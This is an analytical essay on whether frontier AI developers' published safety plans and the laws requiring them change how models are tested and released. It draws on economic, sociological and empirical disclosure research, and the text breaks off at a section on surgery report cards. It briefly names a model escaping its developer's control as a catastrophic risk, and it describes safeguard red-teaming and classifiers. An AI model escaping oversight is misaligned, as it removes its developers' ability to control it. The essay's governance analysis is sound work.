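# Do published safety plans from AI developers change engineering practice?

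## What a published safety plan is and what would count as a change in practice

A safety plan sets out which severe risks an AI developer tests its models for and what it will do if a model reaches a given level of risk. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its plan a Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework ("frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable current models). The plans cover large-scale harm, such as the harm that could follow if a model helped someone build a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control. Investors and campaigners have asked for such plans, and some laws now require them.

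It is hard to tell whether published safety plans change how companies build, test and release models, because outsiders can read the plans but rarely see the work. They do not know which tests a team skipped, or what the launch date was before the safety staff objected. Most of what they learn comes from the company, which has an interest in looking careful. Even a complete record might not show whether a plan changed anything, because a company that tests a model for weapons knowledge might have run the same tests without a plan.

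### The parts of a plan

Most plans centre on a conditional promise. In the post introducing the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) describes the first version as a set of if-then commitments, under which the company should put stricter safeguards in place if a model exceeded a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold. A safeguard is any technical or organisational measure that lowers risk, such as a filter against misuse, limits on who gets access, or protection of the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that hold what a model has learned, and a thief could copy them and run the model elsewhere. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASL). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely open, because it had trouble specifying the right protections for models several generations away.

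Besides setting thresholds and safeguards, someone has to choose the risk domains, design the tests that show where a model stands, make the decision, and revise the plan as models change. California's frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), known as SB 53, lists ten matters that a plan must address, including how the developer sets its thresholds, reviews its safeguards before a release or extensive internal use, uses outside assessors, and secures unreleased weights. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted for the European Union, requires more explanation from companies that sign it. They must justify their risk tiers, estimate when they expect a model to exceed the highest tier their models have reached so far, and describe who is responsible for the risk.

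Suppose a developer is training a model named Heron and has a safety plan that covers two risk domains, biology and cyberattack. Heron would reach the biology threshold if it could give someone with basic scientific training substantial help in making a known biological weapon.

During training, staff run quick automated tests at intervals. Under the EU code, signatories likewise set "trigger points", based on measures such as elapsed time or computing power used, at which they run lighter evaluations. At the second round of tests, Heron answers far more virology questions correctly than the previous model did, so the team schedules a full assessment, which takes weeks. Staff have to draw out Heron's best performance, a task called elicitation, because careless prompting can make a dangerous model look harmless. Biologists question the model at length, and volunteers may attempt laboratory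 tasks with and without its help.

The results may well be unclear. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the passes do not establish that the risk is high either. The company supported a laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Heron's developer faces the same uncertainty and must decide whether to treat the threshold as crossed. Much of its discretion lies in this judgement, and the plan's wording may do little to limit it.

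If the developer takes the cautious view, the stricter safeguards apply, so engineers build classifiers (smaller models that screen users' requests and Heron's responses) and tighten security around the weights. Other staff then try to get past these safeguards. The results go to whoever makes the release decision under the plan, perhaps the chief executive or a board committee, who can release Heron to everyone, release it to selected customers, or hold it back.

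If the classifiers fail their test a week before launch, the company can delay, release Heron in breach of its plan, or change the plan. Under SB 53, a developer has 30 days after a material modification to publish the new text and a justification, so the public might not see the amended rule until after the release it permitted. The amendment procedure therefore deserves as much attention as the thresholds.

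### The plan and its neighbours

An outsider would normally see only the plan beforehand and the system card that the developer publishes with the model. A system card reports the model's test results and the safeguards applied. It mostly describes work already done on one model, whereas the plan covers models that do not yet exist. California requires developers to publish a "transparency report" with each new frontier model, which they may include in the system card. In it, large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to fulfil the plan. The system card is thus the main public record of a plan in use, but the developer writes it and the law requires only a summary.

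A risk report is a broader, periodic document in which a company argues how large the risks from its models are and why they are acceptable. In February 2026, Anthropic committed to publishing one every three to six months, with some redactions, and to explaining in it how its models' abilities, the ways they might cause harm, and its current safeguards fit together. A company can have a sound plan and still make a weak argument in its risk report. For a reader who wants to know how dangerous current models are, the risk report is the better place to start.

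The prospectus belongs to a different branch of law. A company files it before selling shares to the public; in the United States, it is part of Form S-1. It describes to investors what could cost them money, whereas SB 53 does not count a fall in the value of a company's shares as damage. Investors can sue over a material misstatement in a prospectus, but only California's Attorney General can seek a penalty from a developer that breaks its own safety plan.

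A company may also have more than one plan, so the plan that journalists quote may not be the one a court would enforce. Anthropic, for example, describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and addresses the legal requirements in other public documents, including a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals it does not treat as binding, and publicly grades itself against them.

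### From pledges to legal duties

In July 2023, seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test their models inside and outside the company before release, to protect unreleased weights, and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do. The commitments included no thresholds and no consequences for a bad test result.

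Anthropic's first policy supplied both. It took effect on September 19, 2023, according to the company's own list of versions, which has eight entries up to May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI followed with a draft framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind with its own in May 2024. Days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies made promises that nobody could fine them for ignoring. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, to define the thresholds at which risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

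Legislators then adopted the form the companies had developed. In the opening findings of SB 53, the California Legislature credits the major developers with making such frameworks an industry best practice, but finds that not all of them report consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The governor signed the bill on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

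New York's equivalent is the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education). Its current wording comes from an amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which borrows much of the Californian text. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, under the codified statute, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. California's legislators had already cut SB 53's maximum penalty from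 $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

The European Union instead places legal duties on providers of general-purpose AI models through its AI Act, and a code of practice gives them one way to show that they comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code, published on July 10, 2025, as a voluntary tool. It lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. Providers that don't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The Act's rules for these providers have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not begin enforcing them until a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*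 (2025).

| | Scope | Start date | Duty | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California Legislature | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, with annual revenue above $500 million | January 1, 2026 | Write, implement, comply with and publish a plan; review it yearly; publish material changes with reasons within 30 days | $1 million per violation |
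| RAISE Act, New York State Senate | Same size limits; models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York | January 1, 2027 | Same as California, but the plan must describe the developer's methods "in detail" | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Safety chapter of the EU code, Samwald and colleagues | Signatories whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 | Adopt, implement and update a plan; give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy; publish a summary where necessary | None in the code; under Article 101 of the AI Act, 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

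Under the two American statutes, a developer breaks the law if it fails to comply with the safety plan it wrote, or if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it sets thresholds, but contains no threshold of its own and no level of risk above which a release is unlawful, so a developer that promises little has few commitments to breach. The same is true in New York, though the demand for detail there should make an empty plan harder to defend.

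A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would risk a fine of at most $1 million for one violation of California's SB 53, whereas a fine of 3% of its revenue would be $600 million. SB 53 has no rule for counting violations, so a long series of failures could lead to more than $1 million in fines.

The American and European rules also differ in what the public can read. Under the American laws, the company publishes the plan itself on its website. It may redact the plan to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must keep the redacted passages for five years. In Europe, the AI Office receives the complete plan within five business days of its approval. The public gets a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk.

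New York is still setting up its arrangements. Infobae reports that the state opened its registration portal for developers on November 10, 2026, and the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit a week later. A similar law in Illinois, due to take effect in 2027, also provides for independent audits.

### Four levels of effect

A company can satisfy much of this law with a document, so this section separates the effects a plan might have into four levels. At level 1, a document exists. At level 2, it contains checkable claims, which someone outside the company could show to be true or false with evidence they can obtain. At level 3, the company carried out the procedure it described. At level 4, the plan changed a technical or release decision. Only level 4 is a change in practice, meaning a difference in what the company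 tested, built, delayed, restricted or cancelled that would not have occurred without the plan.

Anyone can establish level 1 online, and saved copies of old web pages show when the text changed. Level 2 takes close reading. A critic can test "We will evaluate every three months and publish the date" but not "We will evaluate our models regularly." *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) works at this level, comparing passages from companies' public documents with each safety measure in a draft of the EU code. Such a comparison can show that a company has made no commitment on some point, but not whether engineers kept a commitment that the company did make.

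Level 3 requires records of the work, in the form of dated test results, logs, accounts from staff, or the findings of someone the company gave access to. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy, in October 2024, it reported that it had finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The admission is useful evidence because it suggests that someone at the company was comparing the work with the policy. But the public had to rely on the company's own account, and the remedy included lengthening the interval to six months. An assessor therefore has to check whether a company's compliance record improved because its staff worked faster or because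 the deadline moved.

The EU code should produce better evidence of this kind, at least for officials. After a model goes on the market, signatories must review at least once a year whether they are following their own plans, and the review must cover every instance in which they did not and the reasons for it. They must also keep track of their key decisions on risk so that they can show them to the AI Office on request.

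Level 4 is harder to establish because nobody can observe what the company would have done without the plan. In the Heron example, the classifiers fail their test and the developer delays the launch by six weeks. If the managers would have waited four weeks anyway, because they feared bad publicity or because a large customer insisted, the plan accounts for two weeks of the delay. If they would have waited all six, the plan did not affect the delay, even though the company followed it fully. Likewise, an evaluation that staff ran because the plan called for it belongs to level 3, and it reaches level 4 only if they would otherwise have skipped it.

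Anthropic makes a level 4 claim about itself. It says its policy led it to develop stronger safeguards, citing the classifiers it built to meet the ASL-3 standard, which it put into effect in May 2025. The claim ties a piece of engineering to a written requirement and a date, which makes it more than a general assurance, but it still lacks the comparison. Anthropic also says that some other companies have adopted similar classifiers against biological weapons, and sees this as a sign of its policy's influence. Another possible explanation is that any developer with a model of that ability and a reputation to protect would have built such classifiers.

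Researchers can't observe what a company would have done without a safety plan, but they can approximate the comparison. They can look at one company before and after it adopted a plan, though over the same period its models also became more capable and governments began paying more attention. They can compare companies that have detailed plans with companies that don't, but managers who write detailed plans probably already worried about catastrophic risk. Internal documents or testimony would be better evidence, particularly if they showed that managers intended to release a model and the plan stopped them. Without these, the most persuasive public evidence is a costly decision that soon follows a test result and matches a rule the company published well beforehand.

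A plan can change engineering practice even if no launch is delayed or cancelled. If Heron's engineers had read the plan a year earlier and built their classifiers in time, the launch would have gone ahead on schedule and the plan would still have changed what they built. A change in practice also doesn't always improve safety. A team with doubts about a model might release it because the test score fell just below the threshold, when without a threshold it would have waited.

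## Why publication might change conduct or only produce documents

Economists, political scientists and legal scholars have explained several ways a published document could change what a company does, though they developed most of these explanations for other industries. Sociologists have explained why a company might publish the document and carry on as before. These explanations lead to different predictions, so evidence about AI developers can favour one over another.

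### When silence counts as bad news

A buyer who knows that a seller could prove a product's quality should be suspicious if the seller doesn't. Grossman (1981) builds an economic model on this suspicion in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. He imagines a seller of apples in boxes that hold up to 100. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and can't lie about the number, but may say nothing. If the label reads "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. A box with no label presumably holds none. The seller therefore does best to state the exact number, even without competitors. Economists call this unravelling.

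*Illustration 1.* Suppose three AI developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, have safety quality of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 respectively. Safety quality could be the share of serious misuse attempts that a developer's safeguards stop. Customers know that the three levels are equally common but not which developer has which, and they pay in proportion to the quality they expect. Publishing is free, and anyone can check what a developer publishes.

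| Developers still silent | Quality customers expect from a silent developer | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Alder, Birch, Cedar | 0.6, the average of all three | Alder, which moves from 0.6 to 0.9 |
| Birch, Cedar | 0.45, the average of 0.6 and 0.3 | Birch, which moves from 0.45 to 0.6 |
| Cedar | 0.3 | Nobody, since customers can already infer Cedar's quality |

Now suppose nobody outside the companies can check the claims. Cedar can claim 0.9 as easily as Alder can, so all three do. Customers learn nothing and expect 0.6 from each, so Alder gets less than its quality deserves and Cedar gets more. Grossman's example of an uncheckable claim is a doctor's statement, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is too vague for a patient to test.

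Cedar also has more reason to improve when its claims can be checked. Raising its quality from 0.3 to 0.6 then doubles what customers will pay, whereas the same improvement earns nothing if the claims can't be checked. Unravelling by itself only sorts developers by what they already do, and any change in practice comes from this reward for improving.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same conclusion for a salesman facing a buyer of "extreme skepticism", but points out that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." An outsider can't verify that about an AI developer, which could publish ten accurate test results and leave out an eleventh. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only a few pieces of information, and finds that the salesman then reports the most favourable ones. Much like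 a reader of a long system card, this buyer can infer that everything left out is no better than the worst item he saw, but he can't tell how much worse it is.

Publishing may also harm a developer, for example if details of a safeguard help attackers or competitors. Suppose this harm lowers each developer's payoff by the equivalent of 0.2 in quality. Alder still publishes, since it gets 0.7 by publishing and 0.6 by staying silent. Birch would get 0.4 by publishing and 0.45 by staying silent, so it stays silent and the process stops there. Cedar stays silent too, and readers can't tell it apart from Birch.

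Inconclusive tests give a weak developer another reason to stay silent. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* models a seller who knows that his product is poor and says nothing, so that buyers can't distinguish him from a seller whose tests were inconclusive. Suppose that each developer in the illustration has an even chance of inconclusive results, and can't prove that it has them. Three quarters of the silent developers would then have inconclusive results, with an average quality of 0.6, and the other quarter would be hiding a score of 0.3. Customers would expect a quality of 0.525 from a silent developer, so a developer that knows its quality is 0.3 benefits from staying silent. This objection seems the most damaging one for safety plans, because Anthropic's biology tests have given ambiguous results.

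Customers must also be willing to pay for safety, but most of the people a biological weapon would endanger have no contract with the developer. Grossman shows that when nobody can verify a seller's quality, the seller can offer a warranty against a failure that everyone can observe, and that buyers will distrust a seller who offers less than full cover. A developer might offer such a warranty against a data breach, but no company could pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

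### Who has to read the plan

Unravelling requires customers to draw the right conclusion from what a company does or doesn't publish. Political scientists who study disclosure laws have looked more closely at what real readers do. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes a six-step "action cycle" in which a disclosure rule leads a company to release new information, users take it in and act on it, and the company notices what they did and responds.

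Suppose a hospital group is choosing between two AI models, and one model's system card reports weaker protection against misuse. For the group's choice to lead to better protection, someone there has to find the passage, understand it and think it matters. The group then has to buy the other model, and the developer that lost the sale has to learn why. Finally, that developer has to improve the safeguard, not just the wording of its next system card.

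According to Fung and colleagues, people are likely to use information when it helps them get something they want, reaches them when and where they make a choice, and is easy to understand. A hygiene grade in a restaurant window meets all three conditions. The same conditions apply to the company disclosing the information, whose managers must care about customers' reactions and be able to interpret them. Even then, a carmaker that loses sales over safety may need three or four years to redesign the car.

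They also distinguish effects from effectiveness. A shopper who uses nutrition labels to choose biscuits low in calories but high in saturated fat has responded to the labels but has not lowered her risk of heart disease. Similarly, an AI developer could raise its published score on a refusal test without making its model harder to misuse.

The situation of AI developers is closer to the authors' account of medical errors than to their account of restaurant grades. Telling an error from an unavoidable complication can take a long investigation and expert judgement, and often only a few people are present when the error occurs. Most patients ignore hospital report cards and ask their doctor or family instead. In a later article, *Targeting Transparency*, Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) advise governments to look for other tools when experts have not agreed on how to measure a risk, when nobody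 can communicate it clearly, or when the responsible agency lacks capacity. At least the first condition applies to safety plans, so they are poorly suited to a system that relies on ordinary customers. A few expert readers, such as insurers, large buyers or journalists, might still start the cycle by explaining the documents to everyone else.

Some companies act before their disclosures are published. Fung and colleagues report that manufacturers promised large cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the public first saw the figures. A researcher who compares a developer's conduct before and after it published its plan could therefore miss an earlier change. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* raises a different objection, since its case studies suggest that disclosure rules change behaviour through legal mechanisms rather than persuasion or economic pressure.

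### Rules that require companies to plan

A government can also require a company to plan, whether or not anyone reads the plan. A management-based rule requires the company to study its own risks and write procedures for controlling them. Food processors in the United States, for example, must identify each point in production where contamination could occur, set limits for it, and keep records. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, contrast this kind of rule with two older kinds. Technology-based rules tell a company what equipment or method to use, and performance-based rules set a result it must achieve.

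Planning rules make most sense where companies differ widely or change quickly, so that no single method suits them all, and where the government can't easily measure the harm it wants to prevent. Frontier AI fits both descriptions. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) applies the theory to AI, arguing that regulators know less than developers and that AI takes too many forms for fixed rules or uniform tests. It compares planning rules to a dog's leash, which allows movement but protects others only if a person keeps a firm grip on it. The person who enforces a safety plan usually works for the developer, so a regulator still needs some way to check whether anyone is enforcing it.

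In Coglianese and Lazer's account, a company first decides whether to plan, which costs money, and then whether to carry out the plan. If both steps are profitable, the company needs no rule. If only the planning is unprofitable, the regulator can require planning and leave the rest to the company's own interest. If carrying out the plan is unprofitable, the regulator has to enforce that too. They think that most often neither step is profitable, so a regulator must be able to judge and enforce both. They warn that in voluntary schemes some companies may adopt a plan as a public relations ploy.

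Enforcement can also discourage planning. In the paper's example, a company sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal an improvement worth $1 million, so planning is worth $100,000 on average, before subtracting the cost of planning itself. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a measure that benefits only the public, and the regulator would make the company spend $2 million on it, the average value falls to minus $100,000. The company then prefers not to plan, and if it does plan, it has a reason to hide what it finds. An AI developer in this position might run fewer tests for dangerous abilities, or choose tests that are unlikely to find them. The paper concludes that a regulator who enforces plans must also make the planning visible.

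In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash judge that planning rules can yield positive results, but that the results are unlikely to be large or reliable enough for environmental protection to depend mainly on such rules.

### Support for safety staff

Publication could also change arguments inside the company. In the Heron case, the model's classifiers failed their test a week before launch. Without a plan, the head of safety has to persuade the chief executive that an uncertain danger outweighs several weeks of sales. If a published plan requires working classifiers, the head of product has to explain why the company should break a public promise. The company's lawyers might then side with the head of safety, as might a board member who has never read a virology test.

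Coglianese and Lazer raise a related idea in a footnote. They suggest that planning rules may work by directing managers' attention to problems they would otherwise neglect, but leave this for future research.

This can work even if customers never read the plan, but the plan must be specific enough that the head of product can't simply declare a requirement met, and hard enough to amend that the chief executive can't quickly remove the requirement. If the theory is right, minutes, messages or testimony should show staff citing the plan to win disputes they would probably have lost without it.

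### Policies that stay on paper

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave the classic account of the opposite outcome in a 1977 article. They argued that organisations adopt formal policies partly because governments, professions and the public expect them to. The policies bring legitimacy, and with it money and support, whether or not they help anyone do the work. Because official rules often fit daily work badly, managers let practice differ from the rules and avoid inspecting the gap closely, which sociologists call decoupling.

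Decoupling can happen without anyone lying, because a policy team can write a safety plan in good faith while engineers work to a launch date. On this theory, companies should adopt plans when outsiders begin to ask for them, and the plans should become more alike while the companies' testing continues to differ. The spread of safety plans after the Seoul summit fits that prediction, but it also fits unravelling, in which good developers publish first and the rest follow to avoid suspicion. Unravelling predicts that developers will then be rewarded for doing better work, whereas decoupling predicts that they will be rewarded as soon as they publish a plan.

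Audits may not ensure that a published plan changes practice. Michael Power, a scholar of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often examine an organisation's systems of control rather than the work itself. The organisation learns to produce records that suit an auditor, and the audit becomes a ritual that reassures the public. An auditor of a safety plan could confirm that a risk committee exists, that it met on the right dates and that its chair signed the forms, without finding out whether the developer's tests could have detected a dangerous model. Power's argument is too easy to apply, because a critic could use it to dismiss any audit, but researchers could test it by counting how often auditors repeat a test, report a failure or cause a developer to change something.

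A company can also mislead with true statements. *When Do Firms Greenwash?* treats selective disclosure as a symbolic strategy in which firms appear open by reporting their more benign environmental effects while hiding their real performance. The article's hypothesis is that firms do this less when they are more exposed to criticism. Scrutiny may therefore limit selective disclosure, but it may also lead companies to publish less.

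### The cost of breaking a promise

*Illustration 2.* Suppose a developer has promised to run a test before each release, and skipping the test saves it an amount D, mostly because it can launch earlier. With probability p, somebody finds out and the developer loses an amount L, so its expected loss from skipping the test is pL. If it cares only about money, it runs the test only when pL is at least D, so p must be at least D/L.

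Suppose a developer gains $200 million by skipping a test. If the penalty is a $1 million fine, the developer comes out $199 million ahead even if it is certain to be caught. Even with certain detection, a court would have to count at least 200 violations for the fines to offset the gain. If discovery would instead lose the developer $2 billion in business, a one-in-ten chance of being caught is enough.

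| Loss if someone finds out (L) | Probability of discovery needed (p) | Expected loss if p is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million fine | 200, which is impossible | $100,000 |
| $2 billion in lost business | 0.1 | $200 million |

Lost business looks like a far stronger deterrent than the law in this comparison, but a developer loses the $2 billion only if customers learn about the skipped test and leave. If there is a 30% chance that someone discovers the skipped test and a 25% chance that customers then leave, the combined probability is 7.5%, and the developer still gains by skipping it. A small fine can help because customers can understand an official finding more easily than a dispute about test methods. Whistleblowers, inspectors and outside evaluators raise the chance of discovery.

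The developer could also withdraw the promise. Suppose the promise brings in $50 million from cautious customers, and customers punish a broken promise much more than a missing one. When the only penalty is a $1 million fine, the developer does best to make the promise and skip the test. Now let L be $2 billion and p be 0.5. Breaking the promise costs $1 billion on average and keeping it costs $200 million, so the developer does best to withdraw the promise. Stricter enforcement then produces a shorter plan and no extra test. The developer would keep its promise only if making it were worth at least $200 million.

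*Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) finds a similar effect in a formal model of environmental reporting. In the model, an activist may audit a company and penalise it for publishing good news while hiding bad news. More activist pressure deters this selective reporting but leads some companies to disclose less. The model also implies that companies with better expected performance do not always disclose more, so the length of a safety plan may be a poor guide to the safety of the developer's AI models.

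Unravelling would discourage developers from withdrawing promises, because outsiders would treat a withdrawal as bad news and penalize the developer. Whether enforcement strengthens plans or strips them of commitments therefore depends on whether developers that promise less are penalized.

### Conditions under which publication should work

The theories do not require every condition below to hold. A plan could help safety staff win a dispute even if no customer had heard of it, and a regulator could enforce a plan that customers ignored. But all of these theories predict that publication will produce only documents if no outsider responds, no regulator can see the work, and no employee can use the text.

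| Condition | Who relies on it | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan contains checkable claims | Everyone | Independent readers with the same evidence agree on whether the developer kept each promise | Readers disagree, or only the developer has the evidence |
| Silence is costly | Customers and investors | Developers that withhold results or withdraw promises lose business, funding or staff compared with similar companies | They lose nothing |
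| Readers use the information in time | Customers and investors | Contracts, insurance terms or investment decisions depend on test results or kept promises | Buyers choose on price and performance alone |
| The developer notices and responds | Customers and investors | Managers trace a lost sale to a safety result and then change a test or safeguard | Only the wording of the next document changes |
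| Breaking a promise costs more than keeping it | Customers, investors and regulators | Known breaches led to losses larger than the likely saving, and outsiders find breaches often enough to make pL at least D | Breaches stay hidden, or cost less than the developer saved |
| A regulator can judge the work | Regulators | Officials obtain raw test records and have staff who can find faults in them | Officials check only that the documents exist |
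| Promises survive enforcement | Everyone | Commitments stay as specific after penalties begin as they were before | Developers remove deadlines, thresholds or tests as scrutiny grows |
| Staff can use the plan in a dispute | Safety staff | Internal records show that a cited rule changed a decision | Managers reinterpret or amend the rule whenever it would delay a launch |

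## What disclosure and planning rules did in other industries

Governments have made companies in other industries publish safety records or write safety plans, and researchers have compared companies under these rules with similar companies outside them. Researchers usually use a method called difference-in-differences, in which they measure how much an outcome changed in each group and attribute the gap between the two changes to the rule. If injuries fell by 20% at mines under a new rule and by 7% at other mines, they would attribute a fall of 13 percentage points to the rule. The method works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Researchers can't prove this, but they can check whether the outcome changed by similar amounts in both groups in earlier years.

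### Mine safety records

An explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners on April 5, 2010. Congress responded by adding a disclosure rule to the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law. Mine owners that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must now include the serious safety citations their mines have received from government inspectors. If an inspector finds an imminent danger, most of these companies must announce it to investors within four business days.

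The government's mine safety agency already posted all of this on its website, but an outsider had to work out which subsidiaries and mines belonged to which company. The rule mostly put known facts where investors and executives would see them. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) could therefore measure the effect of wider publicity by itself. It compared 2,726 mines whose owners file with the SEC with 23,533 mines whose owners don't, using records from 2002 to 2013.

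After the rule took effect, citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% at the disclosing mines relative to the others. In a smaller sample that left out the smallest mines, injuries fell by about 13%. This figure covers only injuries that caused death, permanent disability or at least a week's absence. Disclosing mines averaged 1.45 of these per 200,000 hours worked (roughly a year's work for 100 people), so the fall amounts to about one fewer serious injury a year for every 500 workers. The journal version, *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (2017), also reports fewer citations and injuries.

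Output per hour at the disclosing coal mines fell by about 7% relative to other coal mines, which raised labour costs by roughly 0.9% of revenue. This makes the safety result more believable, because a company that had only made its records look better would have had no reason to produce less coal per hour.

The fall in serious citations doesn't seem to have come from inspectors becoming more lenient once those citations had to appear in financial reports. The easiest way to help a company would have been to record a serious violation as a minor one, which companies don't have to disclose, but minor citations fell too. Christensen and colleagues also found no difference between listed and private companies after the Sago mine disaster of 2006, which drew similar attention and led to a law that covered all mines equally. That makes it less likely that public anger after the later disaster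 explains the result by putting more pressure on listed companies. The study's main weakness is that the two groups have different kinds of owners and could have diverged after 2010 for some reason that nobody has measured.

Investors may have supplied some of the pressure. When a company disclosed an imminent-danger order, its share price fell by an average of 0.4% relative to the market over two days, and by 2% if it was the company's first such disclosure. Before the rule, when these orders appeared only on the agency's website, share prices did not measurably change in response. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings, especially funds that advertised socially responsible investing. The price results are statistically weak, however, and executives may have reacted simply because they now had to certify the safety record every quarter along with the accounts.

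### Carbon emissions

Like the mining rule, the British rule on carbon emissions gathered scattered public figures into one number for each company, which the board had to approve. Since 2013, UK companies listed on major stock exchanges have had to state their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Large industrial plants already reported their emissions to a public European registry, because the EU's trading system requires them to hold an allowance for each tonne.

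*The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 UK companies with 104 listed companies elsewhere in the EU between 2009 and 2018. The UK companies' emissions fell by about 8% relative to the others, and their profit margins did not measurably change. Companies with many plants spread over several industries and countries made smaller cuts, perhaps because the head office publishes the emissions figure while local managers run the plants.

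The study's emissions data came from the European registry, where accredited outside verifiers check each plant's figures under rules that stayed the same throughout, so a company could not have achieved the 8% reduction by rewriting its annual report. It could have achieved part of the reduction by moving emissions elsewhere, for example by buying electricity instead of burning its own fuel, or by shifting production outside Europe, where the registry has no data. The UK companies also took on other environmental reporting duties in the same year, and 24 companies is a small group.

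Other estimates of the same rule's effect are larger than 8%. An earlier version of the paper by Downar and colleagues put the reduction at 14% to 18%, depending on the specification. *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) found about 16%, but according to Downar and colleagues it relied on figures that companies had disclosed voluntarily and on private estimates. All three estimates indicate that emissions fell, and the 8% estimate deserves the most weight because outsiders verified the figures behind it.

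More than two-thirds of the UK companies were already reporting emissions voluntarily to the Carbon Disclosure Project, which has no binding reporting standard. Their emissions still fell after the rule took effect, which suggests that requiring a standard figure in a document directors are responsible for can reduce emissions in a way that voluntary publication does not. AI safety plans have also moved from voluntary publication to legal duty.

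### Restaurant grades

In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade in the window. These grades meet all of Fung and colleagues' conditions for useful information, so if disclosure works anywhere, it should work here. Jin and Leslie's 2003 paper, *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose by about 5% and that a restaurant's revenue began to depend on its hygiene. It also reported a 20% drop in hospital admissions for food poisoning compared with the rest of California. Scholars of disclosure cited the result for years.

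Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) repeated the analysis with better data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, and the drop in admissions did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before grading began, so admissions there would have fallen anyway as it passed. In a working paper, *The False Promise of Simple Information Disclosure*, they also applied the original method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading, and found the same apparent effect.

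In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) defend the original conclusion but concede that the drop is not statistically significant when they compare Los Angeles only with the rest of Southern California. Grading might also have improved kitchens outside Los Angeles County, for instance in chains with branches on both sides of the county line. But the end of a regional outbreak would produce the same pattern, so the study can't show that grades prevented illness.

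The data on hospital admissions for food poisoning can't show that the hygiene rules failed either. A few outbreaks account for most admissions, so the total varies for reasons unrelated to the rules. Ho and colleagues found that study designs strict enough to avoid false positives would miss even a substantial effect.

The rise in inspection scores is also hard to interpret, because it may reflect cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors. Christensen and colleagues point out that inspectors in Jin and Leslie's data more often gave scores just above a grade boundary once customers would see the grade. *Fudging the Nudge*, an analysis of more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions, found problems in the design and practice of grading.

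### Report cards for heart surgery

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for coronary bypass surgery. A surgeon can lower their rate by operating better or by avoiding the patients most likely to die.

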